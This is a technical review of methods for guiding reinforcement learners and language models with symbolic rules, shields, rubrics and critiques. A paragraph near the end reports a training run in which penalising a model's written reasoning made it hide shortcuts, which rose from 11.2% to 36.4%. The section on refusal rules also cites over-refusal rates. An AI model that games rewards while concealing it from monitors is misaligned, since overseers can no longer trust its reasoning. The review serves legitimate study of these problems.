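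### A reward that depends on what happened before

A reward machine generalises this record of completed stages. *RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) defines it as a finite set of machine states, a set of facts that are true or false at each step, a rule for moving between machine states when certain facts are true, and a reward for each move. One machine state is the start, and others can mark success or failure.

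Suppose the owner of a household robot tells it to fetch the key and then open the door, so that it can't lock itself out. The door isn't locked, and the robot stores the key in a closed compartment. The machine needs three states:

| Machine state | Fact that moves it on | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | Key picked up | Key stored | 0.5 |
| Key stored | Door opened | Finished | 1 |
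| Finished | None | None | None |

If anything else happens, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. An episode might then run like this:

| Step | The robot's action | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the door | No key | 0 |
| 2 | Closes the door | No key | 0 |
| 3 | Picks up and stores the key | Key stored | 0.5 |
| 4 | Returns to the door | Key stored | 0 |
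| 5 | Opens the door | Finished | 1 |

In steps 1 and 5, the robot performs the same action in front of the same door, and its camera image may be identical, but the reward is 0 in step 1 and 1 in step 5 because of what happened in between. An agent that receives only the image has to learn a single Q-value for opening the door, somewhere between the correct values for the two cases. A reward machine solves this by giving the agent the machine state u as an extra input, so the policy becomes π(a|s,u). The agent then needs no other memory of the past to predict its reward. The robot also can't collect the 0.5 points repeatedly, since the machine never returns to "no key".

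The machine also lets the robot learn more from each step. Opening the door in step 1 earned nothing, but the program can look up that in the state "key stored" the machine would have moved to "finished" and given 1 point. The program can save the step twice, once for each machine state, so the robot learns that opening the door is worthwhile once it has the key, before it has ever tried this. A machine with ten unfinished states can turn one movement into ten training examples. This works here because the door opens the same way with or without the key. If the door were locked, the robot couldn't have opened it in step 1, and the second copy would teach it nothing about using the key.

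A person has to supply the machine and a way to detect each fact. If the detectors are correct, the agent receives exactly the reward the machine specifies for each history. This does not guarantee that the agent will find the best policy or that the machine expresses what the person wanted.

*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested reward machines on three long grid-world tasks, including one where the agent must unlock one door before it can unlock another. Averaged over three training runs, a DQN with reward machines earned nearly the maximum reward on all three tasks. An ordinary DQN, a DQN with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose the actions itself made no progress. These alternatives received a reward only at the end of the task, so much of the difference may come from the intermediate rewards. In a separate test with up to ten tasks at once, agents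 needed both the machine's rewards and a description of its state. Agents given only the rewards performed poorly because they had no information about which subgoal was active, and the learning signal was too weak when they had only the description.

That description was a sentence, such as "pick up a blue key", which a network converted into a list of numbers. Similar subgoals have similar lists, so an agent that has learned to fetch a blue key can use some of that experience to fetch a red one. In one demonstration, an agent solved a new task made of familiar subgoals without further training.

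Detectors make mistakes, and one false "key picked up" would move the machine on too early. Parac and Ardon therefore keep a probability for each machine state. Suppose the robot has a 10% chance of picking up the key at a given step, and a detector that reports 90% of real pick-ups and raises a false alarm in 5% of other cases. When it reports a pick-up, the probability that the robot has the key is

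0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%

The agent receives the change in the total reward it has probably earned so far, which is 0.33 points instead of 0.5. If later images make the pick-up seem less likely, the agent loses part of this reward. The program needs the detector's error rates to calculate these probabilities, so someone still has to check a sample of the detector's answers.

### Tasks written in temporal logic

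Instead of drawing a machine, a person can write a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The owner's instruction becomes

eventually ( key picked up and eventually door opened )

A program can translate a formula like this into a machine with the same three states, provided every episode ends. The formula only specifies which histories satisfy it, so the person still has to decide how many points to give for satisfying it. Formulas are shorter than machines when there are many conditions. They can also express prohibitions, such as "always not in the storage area", and conditions on a single step. In a task from *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025), an agent must reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle.

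### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt, named after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a set of temporal-logic rules added to an agent that already has its own task. The bolt has its own sensors and a state machine that tracks the rules. It gives the agent only the machine's current state and a reward for obeying or a penalty for disobeying, which is added to the task reward. The agent therefore doesn't need to detect the facts that the rules refer to.

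The person supplies the rules, the sensors and the size of the reward or penalty. The policy that maximizes the combined reward for the task and the rules may still break a rule if doing so gains more than the penalty takes away. Suppose a car gains 3 points by running a stop sign. It still comes out ahead if the penalty is 2 points, but not if the penalty is 5. If the sensors detect only half of the violations, however, the 5-point penalty averages 2.5 points per violation, and running the sign is again the better choice.

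PRESCA's penalty works like a very simple restraining bolt with one rule, "never be in the storage area". The penalty was large enough to keep the trained agents out. But a restraining bolt does not prevent violations during training, because the agent learns about the penalty by breaking the rule.

### Shields

Before each move, a shield blocks any action that could lead to a broken rule. The person has to supply the rule and a model of what each action can do, covering at least everything relevant to the rule.

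The program first marks the states that break the rule. It then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield allows an action only if it can't lead to a marked state.

The shield works backwards from failures because waiting to block the final mistake is often too late. Suppose a car chooses an action once a second, approaches a stop line at 10 metres per second, and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. At 22 metres from the line, the shield lets the car keep its speed because it will still have 12 metres left at its next decision. At 12 metres, the shield allows only braking, since another second at the same speed would leave only 2 metres.

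The car never breaks the rule if it starts in an unmarked state, the sensors are correct and the model covers everything that can happen. This holds from the first step of training, even for a random policy and whatever the reward. But a shield that assumes a dry road will start braking too late on a wet one, where the car slows by only 3 metres per second every second and needs 16.7 metres to stop.

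A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. Suppose that during training, an agent controlling a car chooses to drive on, the shield brakes instead, and the program credits the good result to driving on. The agent then learns to choose the dangerous action, so the car is safe only while the shield is on. Crediting the result to braking avoids this, and the program can also penalize the original choice.

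### Rules written by language models

Few people can write a temporal-logic formula, so researchers have language models translate ordinary sentences into formulas and reward machines. In ARM-FM, one model writes the reward machine, along with code that detects each fact and a sentence for each state. A second model critiques the result over several rounds, and a person can approve or correct it. GPT-4o wrote the reward machines for the tasks with locked doors.

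Creus Castanver and colleagues also had open language models of various sizes write machines for 1,000 grid-world tasks. Larger models wrote correct ones much more reliably, but another language model judged the answers and could have missed mistakes it would have made itself.

The detection code in ARM-FM uses the simulator's program, which a robot in a real kitchen doesn't have. Parac and Ardon replace this code with a vision-language model that checks each fact in the camera images. Such models can also score progress through a whole task directly, but they tend to rate an image higher just because it comes later in a sequence. The reward machine keeps track of the order, so the model only has to judge what each image shows. In three simulated environments, this led to higher success rates than rewards taken directly from a vision-language model.

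Studies of temporal logic give clearer error rates. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) divides the work into three steps. A system replaces the specific phrases in an instruction with placeholders, translates the remaining sentence into a formula, and matches each placeholder to a fact in the particular world. The table shows how often the final formula was correct when each system used the best available model for every step:

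| Field of the instructions | NL2TL | NL2LTL | nl2spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 54.4% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| Traffic lights | 60.1% | 38.4% | 33.6% |
| Warehouse | 46.2% | 26.2% | 29.6% |

The systems handled the placeholders and the translation well, and most errors came from matching phrases to facts. A formula can therefore have the right structure but refer to the wrong shelf in a warehouse.

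Language models have become better at translating requirements into formal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models given only a few examples and no special training translated most of the requirements perfectly or almost perfectly. The researchers had rated one requirement as hard, but all the models translated it fully correctly, apparently because its structure was regular. The remaining errors followed patterns. For a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk and the others may only listen, the formulas often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. For another requirement, the models often reversed the "if-then".

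Some mistakes are easy to prevent. *LTLGuard* (2026) improved the formulas of small models by showing them relevant examples and restricting their output to valid grammar, and the weakest models gained most. Other checks need a known correct answer. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests whether a model's formula has the same meaning as a reference formula, using 218,871 requirements from thirteen fields. This test can't check a new rule that a passenger has just given her car, because the rule has no reference formula.

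A rule with its "if" and "then" parts swapped would also pass a grammar check. The stop-sign rule "always, if the car enters the junction, it has stopped" would become "always, if the car has stopped, it enters the junction". A car that drives straight through without stopping satisfies the reversed rule, while a car that stops for a pedestrian has to move off at once. With a restraining bolt, a large enough penalty for hitting pedestrians could still outweigh the reversed rule, but a shield would block the car from braking.

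## Can a learner use symbolic advice that is incomplete or wrong?

A careful person can catch a swapped "if" and "then" by rereading a rule, but rereading doesn't help if the rule's writer didn't know enough about the task. Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, give the example of a household robot that has to reach a spot behind a locked door. Its owner knows about the lock and tells the robot to fetch a key. But she doesn't know that only one of the keys in the house fits, that the robot will run out of battery unless it recharges on the way, or that the door closes by itself behind the robot.

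She could write down what she knows as a symbolic model, which describes a task by facts and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up any key | None | Has key |
| Open the door | Has key | Door open |
| Pass through the door | Door open | In the room, door ajar |
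| Go to the spot | In the room | At the spot |

A planning program can use this model to find a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Suppose the robot then learns each action separately and earns a reward whenever it produces that action's listed effects. It will pick up the nearest key, which doesn't fit. Even with the right key, it will go straight to the door and run out of power there. It will also never earn the reward for passing through the door, because that reward requires the door to still be ajar once the robot is in the room, and it never is.

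### What the adviser has to get right

Guan and colleagues' method, ASGRL, uses the model only as a guide to the order in which facts become true. It requires the facts defining the goal to be true only when the robot has succeeded. It also requires that there be at least one successful run in which the facts become true in the order given by at least one plan.

The owner's model meets both conditions despite its three gaps. In a successful run, the robot picks up the right key, recharges, opens the door, passes through it and reaches the spot. "Has key", "door open", "in the room" and "at the spot" become true in the planned order, even with the detour to the charger. "Door ajar" only needs to be true for a moment, and it is true as the robot passes through.

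The model would fail if the owner believed that the key was inside the locked room and that the robot needed the key to reach the spot. Every plan would then put "in the room" before "has key", but the robot can't enter without the key.

The second condition doesn't identify which plan has the right order, so ASGRL uses only landmarks, which are facts that must become true in every plan, including the right one. "Has key" is a landmark, but "holding the yellow key" isn't, because another plan could use the green key. Apart from the goal, ASGRL keeps only facts that are preconditions of some action. This removes "door ajar", so the robot no longer has to achieve the impossible combination.

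Landmarks divide a long search into short ones. With four possible actions at each of 12 steps, there are about 16.8 million sequences. If landmarks divide the task into three stages of four steps, there are 3 × 4⁴, or 768. But *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) points out that reaching one landmark can leave an agent unable to reach the next. This happens to the robot that opens the door with an empty battery.

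### Several skills for each landmark

ASGRL deals with such dead ends by training several skills for each landmark. A skill is a policy that runs until the landmark becomes true. To encourage the skills to end in different states, ASGRL gives each one this reward:

R = 1 + w · ln(p) if the landmark is true, and R = 0 otherwise

Here w is a weight and p is the probability, estimated from past runs, that this skill led to the end state. With w at 0.5, a skill that ends where no other skill does has a p of 1 and earns the full reward of 1. If two skills reach the same end state equally often, p is 0.5 and each earns 1 + 0.5 × (−0.69), or about 0.65.

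If two skills both fetch the yellow key and one switches to the red key, each skill's reward rises from 0.65 to 1. The program keeps the deduction for sharing below 1, so reaching the landmark always earns more than missing it. But distance can weaken the incentive to switch. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a skill would do better to share the yellow key if the red one were more than 42 steps further away.

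The same reward helps with the battery, even if the owner's model doesn't mention it. The charge level is part of the robot's state, so opening the door with a full battery leads to a different end state than opening it with an empty one. If the robot learns at least two skills for "door open", one of them should include recharging first.

A controller then uses ordinary Q-learning to learn which skill to use for each landmark. Its state can be the list of skills the robot has used so far. If the yellow key never leads to the goal, the Q-value of the skill that fetches it stays low. With three skills for each of four landmarks, the controller has 3⁴, or 81, combinations to choose from. Nobody has to know the right number of skills in advance, because one version of ASGRL starts with a few and adds more until it finds no new end states or reaches a set maximum.

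### Four incomplete models

Guan and colleagues tested ASGRL in a simulated household, a simple version of Minecraft and a game they call Mario, which they adapted from Montezuma's Revenge. They compared it with four other learners. One followed the plan action by action, and one trained a single skill per landmark. Another received potential-based rewards for each landmark it reached, and the last was rewarded only at the goal. The table shows what the model left out and how the learner with one skill per landmark failed:

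| Task | Missing from the model | What the learner did |
|---|---|---|
| Household, first model | Only one key fits | Took the nearest key |
| Household, second model | The lock and the need to recharge | Opened the door without recharging |
| Minecraft | A ladder takes several pieces of wood | Collected one piece |
| Mario | One of two keys is hidden, and the ladder breaks after one use | Went down by the ladder and skipped the hidden key |

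Over ten runs with different random starting points, ASGRL solved all the tasks with high success rates, while all four alternatives failed. In a version of Mario where the agent received images, ASGRL succeeded 90% of the time. When the models were complete and correct, the learners that followed the plan or trained one skill per landmark also succeeded every time. The additional skills therefore helped because the models had gaps.

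Nobody can check the second condition in advance, because that would require already knowing a successful run, which the robot is still trying to find. ASGRL also assumes that it can detect every fact in the model. If a classifier wrongly detected "has key", the skill would stop early and still collect its reward.

The number of skills is also a problem. The less the adviser has said, the more possibilities the skills have to cover, and ASGRL can't distinguish useful differences from trivial ones. If ten lamps in the house can each be on or off, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions of "door open", even without considering the battery. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that learning can become impractical in large state spaces with many trivial details. In the image version of Mario, they grouped end states by pixel similarity, so a change in lighting could affect the grouping more than a small key.

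### Correcting the model from experience

ASGRL works around the gaps in a model without filling them, so the robot may start its next task with the same mistakes. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses experience to correct the model. A language model reads the manual for Craftax, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools, and writes a list of skills with preconditions and effects. A planner puts the skills in order, and the agent learns each one by reinforcement learning. After the first successful runs of a skill, the language model compares its description with what happened and revises it.

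To collect a diamond, the language model first planned for 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron, although 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Correcting such estimates raised the success rate from 67.3% to 88.2%, compared with 46.9% for the best ordinary learner.

The language model receives the record of the whole run, because the start and end alone can be misleading. Suppose a pickaxe needs three pieces of iron and the plan supplies two. In a few runs, the agent happens to find a third piece nearby and succeeds. Judging only by what the agent started with and how those runs ended, two pieces would seem to be enough.

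Zabounidis and colleagues then changed one recipe at a time and measured how often the agent collected a diamond, with and without further corrections:

| Change | No further correction | Further correction |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 iron instead of 1 | 5.4% | 86.1% |
| Iron pickaxe needs 2 wood | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Crafting table needs 3 wood instead of 2 | 0.7% | 86.7% |
| Iron sword, which isn't needed for diamonds, takes 3 iron | 88.1% | 87.0% |

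One wrong number early in a plan can therefore make the rest of the plan fail. Missing preconditions were just as harmful in another task, where the agent has to eat a plant that takes about 600 steps to ripen. The agent must sleep, eat and drink while it waits, but these requirements aren't in the manual. It never succeeded without corrections, but succeeded about 91% of the time with them.

SCALAR can only write corrections in a fixed vocabulary. If no fact describes the battery, the language model can't add "charged" as a precondition. Training partly makes up for this by crediting each skill with the rewards of later ones, so an agent can learn not to grab iron if that leaves it injured next to an enemy. The focus on necessary skills also made SCALAR worse at reaching the dungeon. Its full version entered in 58.4% of attempts, compared with 77% to 97% for the ordinary learners. Those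 learners were rewarded for fighting monsters on the way and became better at surviving, while SCALAR skipped the fights because the plan didn't require them.

In navigation tasks, a learner can get useful corrections from its failures alone. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026), a robot starts with an incomplete map. When it fails to reach the next point on its route, the program updates the map and plans again. This took fewer samples than learning the whole map first.

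### Mistakes in models written by language models

How much a learner has to correct depends on who or what wrote the advice. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) checked 20 plans written by a fairly small language model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, before any agent used them. On average, a plan covered 54.8% of the true subgoals and added about five unnecessary ones, such as "Turn left to face the wall". The check counted a subgoal as covered if at least half of its main words appeared in the plan, so it may have missed some paraphrases.

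These two kinds of error would affect ASGRL differently. If a subgoal is missing, the robot has more to discover as it learns its skills, but the model can still meet the condition. An unnecessary subgoal is harmless if the robot can achieve it on the way to the goal. If it can't, and every plan includes that subgoal, no successful run matches any plan and the guarantee no longer holds.

Language models haven't always been good at finding such errors. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a language model checked whether symbolic models contained mistakes, such as an "unlock door" action that didn't require a key. It was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

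Examples of plans that should work and plans that should fail give a language model more information for repairing a faulty symbolic model. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026) tested this kind of repair in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*. The best language model achieved an F1 score of 0.87, compared with 0.49 for a conventional repair program. But the symbolic models it repaired passed only 82% of the tests on average and 6% in one domain, and the best setting for passing tests reached 92%. These rates are too low for a robot that follows its plan literally. ASGRL needs only one plan with a workable order, but these tests don't show how often the repaired models would meet that condition.

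### Advice with a stated degree of doubt

Advisers sometimes know which parts of their advice are guesses. In *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024), the program accounts for this uncertainty when it combines the advice with the agent's policy. The agent is a car that has to cross a frozen lake, represented by a grid, without falling into a hole. Before training, the adviser rates some cells from −2 (harmful) to +2 (beneficial).

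The program converts each rating into three numbers that add up to 1: belief b that moving to the cell is good, disbelief d, and uncertainty u. If u is 0.5, a rating of −2 becomes b = 0 and d = 0.5, while a rating of +1 becomes b = 0.375 and d = 0.125. The program can calculate u, for example from the adviser's distance to the cell, so she doesn't have to choose it.

If the policy gives a move into the cell a probability of p, the merged probability is

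p′ = p · (b + u) / (1 − p · d − (1 − p) · b)

At first, each of the four directions has a probability of 0.25. After the rating of −2, the probability of moving into the hole falls to 0.143, which is 0.25 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.125). The four probabilities must add up to 1, so the program rescales them to 0.16 for this move and 0.28 for each of the others. The agent then learns from rewards as usual.

The rule amounts to multiplying the odds of the move by (b + u) / (d + u). This factor is 1 if the adviser is completely uncertain, which leaves the odds unchanged, and 0 if she is certain that the move is bad.

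Dagenais and David tested the method on a grid of 12 by 12 cells, a fifth of them holes, with 30 runs of 10,000 attempts each. Without advice, the agent reached the goal an average of 607 times per run. With human advice, the averages were:

| Uncertainty | Advice on 10% of cells | Advice on 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,908 | 7,576 |
| 0.2 | 8,608 | 4,657 |
| 0.4 | 4,727 | 1,718 |
| 0.6 | 2,738 | 1,360 |
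| 0.8 | 1,908 | 629 |

A few confident ratings helped more than doubtful ones did, even when there were twice as many doubtful ratings. Two advisers could also make up for each other's limited knowledge. One was placed at the start and the other at the goal. Each rated 10% of the cells and was less certain about cells farther away. Agents with this combined advice reached the goal 7,552 times.

*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), a follow-up that used the same merging rule, found less benefit from doubtful advice. The benefit was statistically significant up to an uncertainty of 0.4, but not from 0.6 upwards. At 0.6, agents with human advice on 10% of the cells averaged 3,489 successes, compared with 698 without advice. This large difference wasn't statistically significant, which suggests that the results varied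 greatly between runs. In one case, with an uncertainty of 0.8 and simulated advice about the holes and the goal, agents reached the goal only 524 times.

Neither study tested deliberately wrong advice. The human advisers were the researchers, and in the tests shown in the table, the adviser had full information about the map and the program set the uncertainty artificially. Under these conditions, greater uncertainty only weakens good advice. The experiments therefore did not measure how well stating uncertainty limits the damage from wrong advice, which is the reason for stating it.

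The merging rule itself gives some idea of the benefit. Suppose the adviser wrongly rates a safe cell −2. After rescaling, the probability of moving into the cell is 22% with an uncertainty of 0.8 and 8% with an uncertainty of 0.2. With no uncertainty, the probability is zero. Unless the program adds some random exploration, the agent then never tries the move or discovers the mistake, and it can't reach the goal if every route passes through that cell.

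### Letting the advice fade

Advice can also lose influence as the agent gains experience, whether or not the adviser expressed any doubt. According to the review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier method tried to convert any advice into potential-based rewards, which should leave the best policy unchanged, but later work showed that the method could change it. The alternative, Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, leaves the reward alone, applies the advice only when the agent chooses an action, and gradually reduces the advice's influence to zero. Under certain conditions, the agent still learns an optimal policy even if the advice was misleading.

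Misleading advice can still waste a lot of training. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a language model wrote good rules for each part of a task, and the researchers deliberately damaged some of them. A DQN started from these rules and kept using them as guidance while it learned. When the rules for finding a box were faulty, following the advice without learning earned a return of only about 0.2. The DQN eventually outperformed this advice, but it improved much more slowly than with other faulty rules and caught up only near the end of training.

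Because the ladder rule backfired in Kangaroo, Golivand and colleagues concluded that giving no advice may be better when the task is easy.

Fading suits advice about how to reach a goal, because the task's own rewards can eventually replace it, but not advice that expresses what the person wants. If PRESCA's penalty for entering the storage area faded to zero, the agent would learn to go back in for the broken ladder.

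## How do written criteria and critiques train language models?

People can advise a language model in text, the same form as its output. The model's state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of one), and its policy gives every possible token a probability. Someone who dislikes an answer can write "the second step is wrong" without the sensors and classifiers a robot would need. But training still requires a reward for the answer or a target for each token.

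Developers can train a language model on written feedback in two ways. They can write criteria for a good answer, have a grader score the model's answer on each criterion, and combine the scores into a reward. Or they can have the model improve its answer after reading a critique, then train it to give the improved answer without the critique.

### Ten concepts and a weighted sum

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, built a reward model with a concept bottleneck, the design that agents such as SCoBots use in their policies. One network scores a response y on ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety. Another reads only the user's prompt x and gives each concept a weight. The reward is

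r(x,y) = Σ wₖ(x) · cₖ(x,y), summed over the concepts k

Safety can count for much more in a question about medicines than in a request for a poem. The first network outputs each concept score with a variance that measures the score's uncertainty. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted choice.

The concept labels are relative. An annotator looks at two responses and decides which is more coherent, for example, without rating either of them. Labelling every pair on all ten concepts would be expensive, so the program chooses which concept to ask about for which pair. Its rule is expected information gain:

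gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

H is entropy, and the averages are over versions of the model that are plausible given the labels so far. The paper prints the two terms in the reverse order, which would make every gain zero or negative.

Suppose there are two such versions, and one predicts a 90% chance that the first response is more coherent while the other predicts 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each version's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is the difference, 0.53 bits, because the answer will be evidence for one version over the other. If both versions predict 50%, the average still has an entropy of 1 bit, but the gain is zero because no answer could distinguish them.

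Over five training runs, this rule improved the accuracy of the concepts faster than random questions or two other rules did. The accuracy of the predicted choices was about the same with every rule.

In this experiment, GPT-4o, not people, compared the responses on each concept, and the program calculated the overall preferences as a weighted sum of those ratings. The ten concepts were therefore bound to be enough to explain the preferences. People's choices may also depend on qualities that aren't on the list.

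### Rules for refusing a request

OpenAI had already used named criteria to teach a chatbot when and how to refuse. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that some annotators who ranked answers to messages about self-harm favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users elsewhere. Fixing such a mistake in preference labels can mean collecting new ones, whereas a developer can change a written rule directly.

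The method splits the rules into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability φ that each statement is true, and the program adds a weighted sum to the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ

The rules determine which of two responses is better, and the program fits the weights by reducing the loss

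L = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

Suppose the chatbot should refuse a request, and the helpfulness model scores a preachy refusal 2.0 and a polite one 1.5. The loss is 1.5. A weight of −1.5 on "criticises the user" lowers the preachy refusal's score to 0.5, one point below the polite one, so the loss falls to zero.

The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the grader's instructions. Language models wrote the responses used to fit the weights. Human evaluators then compared three chatbots:

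| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules gave the best balance, but the chatbot trained with them scored only 1.3 points higher on the combined score than the one without any safety training. The human labels did worse because they made the chatbot too cautious. In an early run, it refused every harmless request in the test because the labels included too few examples of bad refusals. A better collection of human labels might have narrowed the gap. The rules also depend on a capable grader. The largest grader model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

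### A rubric scored by hand

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, often written for a single question. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where c is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 otherwise. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

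Suppose a learner driver asks whether she has to stop at a stop sign when the road is clear. Answer A says only that she must stop completely. Answer B says the same and adds where to stop and what the fine is, but then says she can roll through slowly at night.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that she must stop completely | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Explains where to stop | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
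| Mentions the fine | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Doesn't suggest that rolling through is acceptable | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 | 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69 |

Answer B gets the higher reward despite its dangerous advice. Any weight above 1.0 for the last criterion would reverse the ranking, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

The next stage of training discards the individual scores. Gunjal and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that generates a group of answers to the same question and gives each one the advantage

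A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If the group contains only these two answers, A's advantage is −1 and B's is +1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a difference of 0.03 count as much as a difference of 0.5. Training then makes every token in B more likely, including those in the sentence about rolling through. A developer can look up which criterion B failed, but training uses only the total score.

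Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than fixed weights, although it is harder to inspect. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| Source of the reward in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
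| Rubric written by a language model | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by hand had no advantage over rubrics that a model wrote from good answers, but the model's rubrics were clearly worse when it wrote them without those answers. A single list of generic criteria for all questions also did worse than a separate rubric for each question. GPT-4o mini, a small model, was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce answers that this judge scores highly.

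### A hundred graded examples

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that rewrites a user's question so that a search engine finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained what made them good or bad. The researchers turned these explanations into four criteria: keeping the question's intent, keeping its names and numbers, being specific, and being well formed. A language model scores each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, and the researchers combine the weighted total with a measure of how well the search worked.

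These finer scores help because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of p and groups of G answers, the probability that a pass-or-fail reward produces such a group is

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

For p = 0.1 and G = 8, this is 43%. In the experiment, 44% of groups had differing rewards when the reward was blended, but only 6.5% did when it was pass-or-fail. Search results improved by up to 6.7%.

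Bansal and colleagues developed the method for fields such as finance, where no program can check the answers. But they tested it on general-knowledge questions with known answers, and the search part of the reward checks whether a document contains the answer, so the results don't show that the experts' rubric would be enough where no answer is known. Rubrics can also add to automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that in mathematics they can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer.

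### Recovering the reasons from the number

Most reward models output a score without any named criteria. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to explain such scores. The explainer reads two responses to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain why one scored higher, such as opening with a summary. A program tests each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The explainer then trains on pairs of explanations, one that passed and one that failed.

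For one reward model, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32% to 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o. For two other reward models, the best explainers reached 41% and 45%. More than half of the explanations still failed at least one test, and some may have passed because the rewriting also changed something else.

The explanations can help repair a reward model. If they show that it favours a superficial feature, the program adds that feature to responses people rejected and trains the model to keep preferring the responses they chose. This made the reward models harder to exploit and largely preserved their general accuracy. However, the explainer identifies only what the reward model responds to, not why people made the choices that trained it.

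Criteria can also fail because the grader sees only what the model writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Fewer mentions therefore didn't mean fewer shortcuts, and Google cites the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

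### Learning to do without the coach

A developer can train a model to act without advice as it would with advice, instead of turning the advice into a score. Watkins, Darrell and colleagues (2022) did this in *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* with agents that move through simulated rooms and mazes. A coach can tell the agent which action to take, mark a point to head for, or set a subgoal such as "Open the blue door".

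The agent first learns by reinforcement learning to follow advice, with a reward for doing what the coach said. This produces a policy q(a|s,τ,c), which depends on the state s, the task τ and the advice c. The coach then guides the agent through a new task while the program records its actions. Finally, a second policy that receives no advice learns to imitate the recording by maximising

Σ log π(a|s,τ), summed over the recorded steps

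The coach only has to mark a few points in a maze, whereas a full demonstration would require her to control every movement. A simulated four-legged robot hardly learned to follow such points from rewards alone, so Watkins and colleagues guided it with simpler advice and trained it to produce the same movements when it received only the points.

Each piece of advice, demonstrated action or reward counted as one unit of supervision. In a simple maze with the best type of advice, the method needed an eighth as many units as demonstrations and less than a twentieth as many as ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures include the units used to teach the agent to follow advice, which saved units overall once the agent had four new mazes to learn. But this measure assumes that marking a point takes no more work than pressing an arrow key.

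Most of the advice came from a program. A small test used human coaches, all researchers at Berkeley, with only two or three training runs per condition. Thirty minutes of coaching worked about as well for the four-legged robot as ordinary training with thousands more units of feedback. In the rooms, coaching had a slightly lower average success rate than demonstrations.

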